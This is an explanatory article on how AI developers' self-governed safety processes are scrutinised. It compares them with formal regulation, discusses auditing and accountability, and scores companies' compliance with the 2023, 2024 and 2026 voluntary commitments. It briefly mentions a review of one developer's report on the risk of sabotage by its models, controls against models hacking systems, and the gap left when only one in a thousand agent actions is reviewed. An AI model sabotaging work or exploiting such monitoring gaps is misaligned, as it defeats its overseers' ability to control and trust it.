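# Scrutiny of industry-run and self-governed AI safety processes

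## What are self-governed AI safety processes, and what does scrutinising them involve?

AI safety processes are the procedures a company uses to find out whether an AI model could do serious harm, and to decide what to do if it could. They include tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and rules on when a model is too risky to release. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), designed many of these procedures themselves. They also run the tests, interpret the results and make the decisions. When outsiders take part, the developer has usually invited them.

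In self-governance, or self-regulation, a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. Scrutiny is examination by people who can obtain information, question decisions and judge them. A self-governed process can receive a lot of scrutiny or almost none.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and formal regulation

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), a law on television and video platforms, describes self-regulation as a voluntary initiative in which businesses and other groups adopt guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". The same groups monitor and enforce these guidelines.

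A recent AI example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company undertakes to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Despite the president's signature, the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* reports that the document creates no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance, and leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Officials met the companies again on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that emerged: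 an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies still write those standards. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, rightly calls the American approach a "self-regulatory framework".

Co-regulation adds a public authority, which approves, supervises or enforces rules that industry writes or applies. Under the 2018 directive, the authority's role includes recognising the scheme, auditing its processes and funding it, and the state should be able to step in if the scheme misses its objectives. The European Union's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), since superseded, defined co-regulation as the legislature setting objectives in law and entrusting industry with reaching them. It also ruled out both self-regulation and co-regulation wherever "fundamental rights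 or important political options are at stake". The nearest example for AI is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies and others, and the European Commission approved it. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

Formal regulation consists of legally binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces. One example is the AI Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour and then treating them unjustifiably badly because of the score). A company that breaks the ban faces a fine, even if its own policy allows the practice.

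There is a respectable case for leaving some of the work to industry. Developers hold technical knowledge that regulators lack, and the National Law Review's analysis warns that a regime which prescribed every safeguard could soon be obsolete. The 2018 directive makes a related point about media: measures work better when the service providers actively support them. It also attaches conditions. Codes need specific targets, independent monitoring and effective enforcement, and the threat of legislation in the background helps to secure compliance. Self-regulation may complement the legislator's duties, on this view, but may not replace them. (When self-regulation is legitimate is a larger question, with its own theories.)

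Voluntary arrangements also differ from one another. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) discusses an American executive order under which developers may give the government limited access to certain models shortly before release. Such a review lets the two sides exchange information, but it does not by itself supply a standard or a way to assess whether a company has kept its commitments. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes and has an interest in selling the stricter kind, but its distinction between voluntary review and accountability is sound.

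### What the processes produce

Six kinds of process come up again and again, and most of them end in a document.

- A voluntary promise produces a public statement of what a company intends to do, sometimes with a date attached.
- A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them; the system card, a document that the developer publishes with the model, then reports the tests and safeguards.
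- An internal review board, made up of staff or directors, produces a recommendation or a decision on whether to release a model, usually in confidence.
- An outside evaluation produces test results, which may reach the public in full, as a paragraph in the system card, or not at all.
- An industry forum, such as the Frontier Model Forum that several large developers founded in 2023, produces shared guidance on good practice.
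- A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, produces technical standards against which a company can seek a certificate.

### Who does the assessing

The usual scheme sorts assessors by their relation to the company. In the version in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a first-party audit is one that a company conducts on its own products. A second-party audit is conducted by or for a party that has a contract with the company, such as a city that buys a facial recognition system and wants it checked for bias. A third-party audit is conducted by an ostensibly independent body, engaged specifically for the audit and usually working to a standard fixed in advance.

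The literature does not follow this scheme consistently, so one hired firm can have three different labels. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired and calls hired ones "external". *AI auditing* (2024) counts any auditor with a contract as "internal", including the "independent auditors" under the EU's Digital Services Act. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a second-party auditor may be another team in the same organisation.

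| Assessor | *Outsider Oversight* | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | *Pragmatic auditing* | *AI auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First-party | Internal | First-party, or second-party if another team does it | Internal |
| A firm that the developer hires and lets inside | Third-party | External | Third-party | Internal |
| A journalist or academic with no contract and no inside access | Not conventionally an audit | Third-party | Black-box audit | External |

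In the debate about frontier AI, "third-party" generally means an organisation separate from the developer, regardless of who pays, so the term alone is not evidence of independence. Readers who see it in a system card still have to find out who chose the assessor, who paid, and who controlled the report. Disagreement over the term also reflects a trade-off between access and independence. A contract with the developer gives assessors access but may create a conflict of interest. Assessors without a contract are freer but, as *AI auditing* notes, typically struggle to get the information they need.

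### Testing a model and auditing a company

Assessments also differ in what they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations behind them, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. In an audit, which is more demanding than either, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a stated standard.

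Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluator asks the model a few hundred questions and scores the answers. An auditor of the company would also want to know whether the tested version is the one customers received, whether anybody left out unfavourable results, who can overrule the safety team, and how well the company protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). The auditor cannot learn any of this from the model's answers. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to assess one component and conclude that the whole organisation is safe. They add that a model can cause harm even if the company only uses it internally.

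Much published work described as auditing falls short of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of integrated AI systems, sets three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and assessment of the system as a whole. The review included only work that met the third condition. It found that most of the audits lacked an independent external auditor, found similar shortcomings on standards, and concluded that the work looked more like evaluation. But over 66 per cent of the sample were concepts or proposals, so the findings are better evidence about a young research field than about commercial practice.

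Brundage and colleagues report that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. The closest examples they name include a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They place this review at the lowest of four proposed levels of assurance. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, and others work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems. These authors have a stake in the growth of auditing, although the paper's description of how little access evaluators had reflects poorly on their own field.

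### Accountability as a relation

An audit report can be ignored, so examination alone does not create accountability. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out a widely used framework for accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

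The forum may be a parliament, a court, an inspector, a professional tribunal or even a journalist. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and why. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely volunteering information. The sanction need not be formal or come from the forum itself. In many countries, an ombudsman cannot punish anybody but can expose a failure that parliament then acts on. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator with no power to stop a release can still help hold a developer to account, provided that somebody with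 the power to act on the findings reads them.

Under this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not necessarily lead any specific forum to scrutinise it. For example, publishing a system card does not oblige an AI developer to answer to anyone in particular. Bovens accepts that an obligation can be self-imposed, as with voluntary audits, so a company that governs itself can still be accountable. Whether it is depends on what it has committed to and whether it can withdraw from those commitments.

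The framework has limits here. Bovens wrote about public bodies, though his framework extends easily to private companies because the actor can be an organisation. Accountability in this sense also comes after the fact. Actors may behave better because they expect to be judged, but a judgement made after someone has stolen a model's weights cannot undo the theft.

### Five questions, and a kitchen

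Bovens's stages turn readily into questions that one can put to any safety process:

1. Who can see the evidence?
2. Who can question the company?
3. Who judges?
4. What follows from a bad judgement?
5. Who can change the standard?

The first three questions follow the stages of informing, debating and judging, and the fourth covers the consequences. The fifth goes beyond Bovens's list. Judging requires a standard, which in many of Bovens's examples comes from a statute or a professional code. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts "formulating and applying normative standards" as part of accountability. An actor that writes its own standard can avoid an unfavourable judgement by changing it. For each question, it also helps to ask whether the company could refuse.

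Suppose a restaurant inspects its own kitchen. The owner writes a hygiene checklist, the cook fills it in every night, and diners can read on a notice by the door that the kitchen passed. Only the owner and the cook can see the evidence. A diner may ask about the fridge, but the owner may decline to answer. The owner decides whether the kitchen passes, and loses a night's takings if it closes. The owner also decides what happens after a bad result, unless somebody falls ill and can trace it to the meal. If the fridge runs at eight degrees when the checklist allows five, the owner can repair the fridge or amend the checklist, which costs less.

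The kitchen may still be clean. The owner is there every night, knows which fridge door sticks, and has a reputation to lose, so self-inspection may well catch faults that an annual visit would miss. But a careless owner can hang up the same notice as a careful one, so customers can't tell from the notice how careful the inspection was.

If the owner hires a hygiene consultant, one more person sees the fridge and can question the cook. However, the consultant reports to the owner, who may ignore the report and hire someone more lenient next year. A public inspector changes the answer to all five questions, because the inspector can enter, open the fridge, question the cook, judge the kitchen against a code that the owner did not write, and start proceedings that may close it. But inspectors come rarely, miss things, and may grow too friendly with the trade. In severe cases this amounts to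 regulatory capture, where the checker serves the industry instead of the public. European food law combines the approaches in a way that is close to co-regulation. It requires most food businesses to write their own plan for controlling hazards, and has inspectors check the plan and the kitchen.

Customers can also impose consequences. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, as evidence that companies will voluntarily pay for certification if people avoid products without it. They also cite the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, after which distrust spread between companies and lasted for years, so one producer's failure can seriously harm its honest competitors.

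A kitchen inspector can measure a fridge's temperature and compare it with a settled standard. Frontier AI is harder to inspect because much of the relevant evidence is confidential and takes an expert to interpret, and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for assessing it as nascent.

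## Does self-governance receive as much scrutiny as formal regulation?

In the United States, a federal agency generally has to publish a draft of a binding rule, invite objections and give reasons that a court can examine. A company that writes a safety framework has few such duties, so formal regulation gives outsiders more power to obtain answers. It is harder to establish whether regulators also attract more criticism than companies do, and industry can dominate formal rule-making too.

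### How an agency changes a rule, and how a company does

Suppose Congress authorises an agency to set security rules for AI, and the agency drafts a requirement that developers keep the weights of their most powerful models on isolated computers. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency must generally publish the proposal, let anyone comment in writing or at a hearing, and consider the comments before it issues a final rule. It must also state the rule's basis and purpose, and in practice it answers the main objections, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored them.

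Congress can then question the agency's officials, cut its budget, or cancel the rule by a resolution that the president signs. Anyone can ask for the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if it refuses, although the agency may withhold trade secrets and some internal discussions. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to set it aside.

These checks also apply when an agency weakens or repeals a rule. In 1981 the federal road safety agency dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held in *State Farm* that the agency had not adequately explained the reversal.

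Suppose a company has the same isolation requirement in its safety framework and wants to drop it because it slows research. The company can discuss the change in private, adopt it and publish the new text. It may consult outside experts, but it chooses them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, but they can publish it after making the change.

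| Check | Agency that makes or repeals a rule | Company that adopts or changes its own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Published proposal | Generally must publish a draft | Need not publish a draft |
| Public comment | Anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments | May consult people of its choice, with no duty to consider objections |
| Stated reasons | Must explain the rule, and in practice answers the main objections | May explain itself voluntarily; California requires large developers to justify material changes |
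| Legislative oversight | Congress can summon officials, cut funds and cancel the rule | Congress can summon executives, but needs a new law to override the policy |
| Freedom of information | Anyone can request records and sue over a refusal | Requests reach only what the company has given to an agency, minus trade secrets |
| Court review | A court can set aside an unlawful or badly reasoned rule | No general court review of whether the policy is reasonable; authorities can sue over deceptive statements |

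The middle column makes the government's process look somewhat better than it is. Agencies can issue guidance without a comment period, and can skip the comment period for a binding rule if they show good cause. Presidents have even more freedom. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety without seeking public comment, much as a company might withdraw a policy.

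The right-hand column has one check with legal force. BBB National Programs, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that a company's public commitment is a "representation in commerce", so the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities can enforce it under laws against unfair and deceptive practices. But a deception case depends largely on whether the company did what it said. If a company openly lowers its standard before acting on the lower one, the authorities have a much weaker case.

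### The public record of a government consultation

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public 34 questions about how to hold AI developers and users accountable. The notice from NTIA (2023) covered "self-regulatory, regulatory, and other measures", so the consultation was partly about self-governance. Four days after the June deadline, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 comments, which anyone could read on a government website.

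According to NTIA's final report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*, about 1,250 comments came from individuals and about 175 from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Of the 175, industry and its trade associations supplied about 48 per cent, non-profit advocacy groups 37 per cent, and universities and other research organisations 15 per cent. An NTIA employee read every comment, and the report's notes cite comments by name and page. A reader who doubts NTIA's claim that more than 90 per cent of organisational commenters stressed data protection can look up what Google DeepMind or the US Chamber of Commerce wrote.

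A record like this also lets readers check other people's summaries of it. BBB National Programs, which had submitted its own comment, analysed a sample of the responses and reported an "overwhelming consensus" on several points, including that self-regulation is preferable to government standard-setting. It did not give the sample's size, and it referred to "thousands of individuals" where NTIA counted about 1,250. Its stake in self-regulation is a reason to check its reading against the comments.

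In its report, NTIA itself called for stricter measures, namely independent evaluations of AI systems and consequences for those who impose new risks, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

However, NTIA held the consultation to gather evidence for a report, not to make rules, and the report did not require any company to submit to an audit. Public records can also be incomplete. In the federal AI consultations that Tran and colleagues studied, agencies had left 146 comments unpublished, and the researchers filed a freedom-of-information request for them. Researchers cannot use such a request to find out what advisers told a company about a draft safety framework.

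### One attempt to grade public and private arrangements

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, graded six arrangements on the same scale. They were:

- the use of risk-scoring software in American criminal sentencing
- the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI
- the EU AI Act
- international nuclear safeguards, which people often propose as a model for AI
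- the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models
- the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, including their safety frameworks.

Rost took six dimensions from political theory, asked one question about each, and answered it for every arrangement with "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing". Half of the 36 ratings appear below.

| Dimension | Question, in brief | Voluntary commitments | FDA regime | EU AI Act |
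|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Are there public justifications that those affected could reasonably accept? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |
| Accountability | Can an independent forum get information, demand justification and impose consequences? | Failing | Strong | Strained |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct, constrain or halt the AI system? | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| Non-domination | Can affected people effectively contest decisions? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |
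| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works best? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Institutional resilience | Are there back-ups if one part fails? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |

The accountability row, which uses Bovens's three stages, is the most relevant to scrutiny. The FDA reviews evidence before a device reaches the market, publishes summaries of its decisions and maintains a database of harmful events. Advisory committees and Congress provide forums for debate, and the agency can order recalls. Rost argues that under the voluntary commitments, companies choose what to disclose, no forum can demand a justification, and nobody can impose consequences.

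These grades depend heavily on one person's judgement, as Rost acknowledges. Rost designed the framework, chose the cases and assigned every grade without a second rater, and also runs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI. The paper sets out indicators for each grade, so readers can dispute particular ratings. For example, Rost accepts that another analyst might give the FDA "adequate" for accountability because manufacturers supply much of the information about devices already on the market.

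Some grades are hard to reconcile. The UK institute gets "failing" for corrigibility because it cannot compel a developer to change or withhold a model. The voluntary commitments give outsiders no such power either, but Rost grades them "strained" because companies can correct themselves. The question was about external mechanisms, so "failing" looks more consistent, and Rost concedes that a reviewer could argue for it. Rost is too harsh on the commitments, however, in saying they have no external verification. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report was at least a limited form of it, and companies can face consequences under consumer protection law for breaking a promise.

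The FDA would remain well ahead if any of these grades moved up or down one step. But it may have the easier job. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, 76 per cent of them in radiology and none generative AI. Most were narrow systems whose performance its reviewers could still assess. Rost's sample cannot separate the quality of an institution from the difficulty of what it oversees, a limitation the paper states prominently.

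The EU AI Act is a more relevant comparison because it covers general-purpose models, and it scores only "strained" for accountability. Rost gives two main reasons: the Act relies heavily on companies assessing their own high-risk systems, and only three of the 27 member states had designated both required national authorities by early 2025. The lack of designated authorities may be temporary, but the reliance on self-assessment shows how a law can incorporate self-governance.

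### Counting the criticism

Rost's ratings cover the design of institutions, so they don't measure how often people criticise companies or regulators. Measuring that would require counts of comments, hearings, papers and news articles. Some of these counts exist for government. Tran and colleagues identified 40 federal requests for comment on AI, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response. These requests drew 13,698 comments in total.

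The total overstates the amount of careful examination. The researchers discarded 10,452 comments that were less than two pages long. Individuals had written 8,327 of these, and most of the rest were form letters. After removing duplicates and unreadable files, the researchers had 2,664 comments left, about a fifth of the original total. A short comment can still make a good point, but each copy of a form letter should not count as a separate examination.

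*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, discusses an earlier analysis of 1,000 news articles in which journalists quoted corporate voices far more often than any others. No civil society voice was among the 25 most quoted. The paper also cites a finding that company representatives supplied 67 per cent of the quotations in the *New York Times*'s coverage, against 6 per cent from civil society. Journalists may quote a company to challenge it, so these figures do not show that the coverage was friendly. They do mean that the number of articles about a company's policy is a poor measure of how hard anyone has questioned it.

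None of these counts compares criticism of company frameworks with criticism of bills or regulations. A fair comparison would start from matched cases, such as a company's revision of its security requirements and a proposed rule on the same subject in the same year. For each case, researchers would count the separate critical documents, excluding form letters and reposts, and record who wrote each document and whether the writer had non-public evidence. They would also record whether the company or agency replied with reasons and whether it changed the text.

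Counting objections to self-governance and to formal regulation would give a lopsided comparison. An agency's docket collects objections in one place, while objections to a company's framework are scattered across newspapers, academic papers, forums and social media, so the count would depend on where the researchers looked. There are also far fewer frontier developers than regulators, and a famous company may attract more attention per document than an obscure agency does.

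### Industry influence on formal rules

Formal procedures are open to regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it through particular mechanisms. By this definition, industry participation alone is not capture, and it may be useful.

The researchers interviewed 17 experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, such as arguing that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as private meetings and lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies managing information, usually by withholding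 it.

Industry also has far more people working on policy. According to 2023 figures cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI. In the same year, 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

Legislative hearings have the same imbalance. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Senators could ask executives questions that an online critic could not. But when most participants come from the industry, legislators may hear few alternatives to its account of what AI is and how government should treat it.

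Some writers see regulatory capture as a reason to be cautious about regulating at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rules tend to reflect the preferences of concentrated industry groups over time, because these groups have more resources and more at stake than the general public, and that rapid technical change makes this worse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central regulator would face pressure from AI companies and also from lawyers, healthcare providers, universities and media companies with positions to protect from AI.

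The evidence for unequal access is better than the evidence that capture has happened. Most of Wei's interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many worried about how much influence industry had. The interviews took place in early 2024, and the 17 experts, recruited partly through personal referrals, were not a representative sample. In 2026, Birhane and colleagues described capture as an emergency. They identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but they say their study does not measure how much capture occurs.

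Public comments provide a more direct test of the theory that companies gain control by overwhelming officials with technical information. Tran and colleagues found little support for it. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. But trade associations often represent the same businesses, and the researchers left out appended reports, which might contain company evidence. They also could not tell what effect any citation had on officials, and a company that regularly meets officials in private may have little need to cite sources in its public comments.

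If the worry about capture is that the industry will write lenient rules for itself, self-governance has that problem from the start. As Rost points out, voluntary commitments involve no external body to capture. However, a captured regulator can do damage that a single company cannot, because its rules bind everyone. In the classic theory, established firms use strict rules to keep out new competitors. Only three of Wei's interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. Most were more worried about regulation being too weak or absent.

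Researchers can study industry influence on government partly because governments keep records. Lobbying disclosures, lists of meetings and comment dockets supplied many of the figures above. Companies have no duty to keep a comparable public record of who argued for a lower safety threshold and what reasons they gave.

Company policies can also shape the law. Experts told Wei and colleagues that Anthropic's framework and the 2023 White House commitments could set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial, and a tested company practice may well be a sensible basis for a rule. But if legislators adopt a company's practice without much inquiry, its rivals will also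 be bound by a decision that nobody outside the company could question.

### Criticism and the right to an answer

Company frameworks attract informed criticism. When Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety researchers write, accused the company of "quietly backpedalling" on its commitments. METR has compared developers' frameworks and found no common threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability. Such critics may know much more about the subject than most people who send comments to a federal agency. But as Rost notes, no external body could make Anthropic justify the 2025 revision, and the company rewrote the framework again in February 2026.

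An agency that dropped a comparable requirement from a binding rule would have to give reasons, and a court could reject them. Even so, critics may have less influence than they hope for. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, described by Tran and colleagues, found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the places where agencies cited public comments. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, which Love interprets as a way to build a record that will hold up in court while keeping control of the policy.

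An agency's duty to consider comments produces explanations more reliably than changes. An explanation is still useful because a litigant can challenge it, a legislator can ask about it, and a later administration has to address it before reversing the rule. A company under pressure from its staff or customers might change course much faster than any agency could. But it can choose which critics to answer, and outsiders usually need a subpoena or a lawsuit to see the documents behind the answer.

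## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

AI companies have kept some of their promises to governments and missed or weakened others. On many more, they have published too little for outsiders to judge. The main promises are the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

### The White House commitments of 2023

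In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

- have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with other companies and with governments
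- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests
- do research on risks to society
- apply AI to major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The commitments remained in place when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

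Much of the wording was loose. Companies would "work toward" sharing information, and they committed "generally" to protecting children. The July text also covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it didn't apply to a company's next model if that model fell short of GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. The September text instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. But the White House created no system for monitoring whether companies kept their promises.

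### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They then scored each company on each indicator, using only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if the documents fell short or the researchers found none. Two of the four researchers separately assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 363 of them, about 76 per cent. All four settled the rest by discussion.

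One indicator covered the promise of "a robust insider threat detection program", a way of spotting employees who might steal or leak model weights. To earn the point, a company had to show that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme. OpenAI scored 0 because the researchers found no evidence of one. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce offer customers security services of this kind, but they also scored 0 because none had clearly disclosed that it protected its own models in the same way.

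This indicator was one of three for model-weight security. Anthropic also earned the point for securing the systems that hold its weights, but not the one for limiting which staff could access them. It therefore scored 67 per cent on weight security.

The average for the whole group differs between versions of the paper. The September 2025 revision, used here, gives 53.3 per cent. The conference paper by Wang and colleagues gives 54 per cent in its abstract and 53.3 per cent in its results section, while the abstract on the conference website gives 52 per cent.

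OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7), Microsoft (73.3), and Amazon and Meta (66.7 each). These six companies, which made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | Average score |
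|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Model-weight security | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

The high score for watermarking is misleading. Half of the companies did not make models that generate audio or images, and the researchers gave each of them the full four points by default, which raised their overall scores by 13 percentage points. The eight companies to which the promise applied still averaged about 84 per cent.

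The average score for model-weight security is low, but the exact figure depends on how Palantir, a data analysis company, is counted. The average is 17 per cent in the abstract, where Palantir scores zero, and 22.9 per cent in the results section, where Palantir gets full marks by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Without Palantir, the average is about 18 per cent.

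A more serious problem with the zeros is that the researchers scored each company on its flagship model, and several of the companies with a zero, including Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, let anyone download that model's weights. The promise covered "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it still applied to these companies before release. But a zero is less alarming for a company that gives its weights away than for one that keeps them secret.

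Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the promises had changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do so anyway. The scores are also out of date, since they describe companies at the end of 2024, when OpenAI's flagship was o1 and Anthropic's was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### What the companies said about their record

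On the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done to meet them, and all except Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as showing evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of it on information sharing, rewards for reporting flaws, and public reporting.

Some companies said they had kept promises when the researchers did not agree. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Their reading is better because the promise covered matters such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards, whose details companies have good reason not to publish. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who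 find security flaws, but had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

Anthropic went further than most companies by publishing a page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. The researchers recommended that other companies do the same, but noted that the page gives Anthropic's own view of its compliance and does not establish that it met their standard.

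### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several had also signed the White House commitments. Others were based outside the United States, including Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu in China.

This time the central promise had a deadline. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable. If the company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

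Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, states that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework 16 months after the deadline. The index also urges Mistral to publish a full one. The largest American developers have all published frameworks and updated them.

Companies' promises to pause have held up less well. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger level. Some now make pausing conditional on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

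The companies have a serious argument for the change, which is that if one careful developer pauses and its rivals continue, the danger may remain while that developer loses influence. But competition existed in May 2024 too, and the Seoul text made no exception for it. The text did let each company set its own threshold for intolerable risk, so a company can redefine that threshold, go ahead, and still claim to have kept its word.

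### The White House Accord of 2026

The Accord on Super Intelligence is shorter than the 2023 commitments and focuses on how companies check themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page agreement with four layers: internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially where they could assist cyber, biological or chemical attacks. They should also prevent models from hacking or entering computer systems unintentionally. The internal team and the auditor each assess whether the controls work as intended and report to the committee.

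Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft had joined both earlier sets of commitments.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the Accord's aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as the companies intend. "The idea isn't that this is the only thing that we will ever do," he added, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The Accord's text allows for governments to turn its measures into law later.

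The external auditor is an advance on 2023, when the companies promised outside red-teaming of models but no outside check on their controls. But the Accord omits much of what would make the check reliable, including penalties, deadlines, named auditors and a supervising agency. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord specifies no single testing method. Two auditors could therefore approve two companies after very different examinations.

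The auditor's task is also narrow, because it is to check whether the controls work as the company intended, not whether they are sufficient. If a company decides to review one in every thousand actions that its AI agents take on outside computer systems, an auditor may confirm that it does so, but the agents could still do a great deal of damage in the other 999.

The findings then go to the company's own board. None of the four layers includes publication, whereas the 2023 commitments included a promise of public reports. Researchers repeating the scoring exercise for the Accord could therefore have less evidence than Wang and colleagues had.

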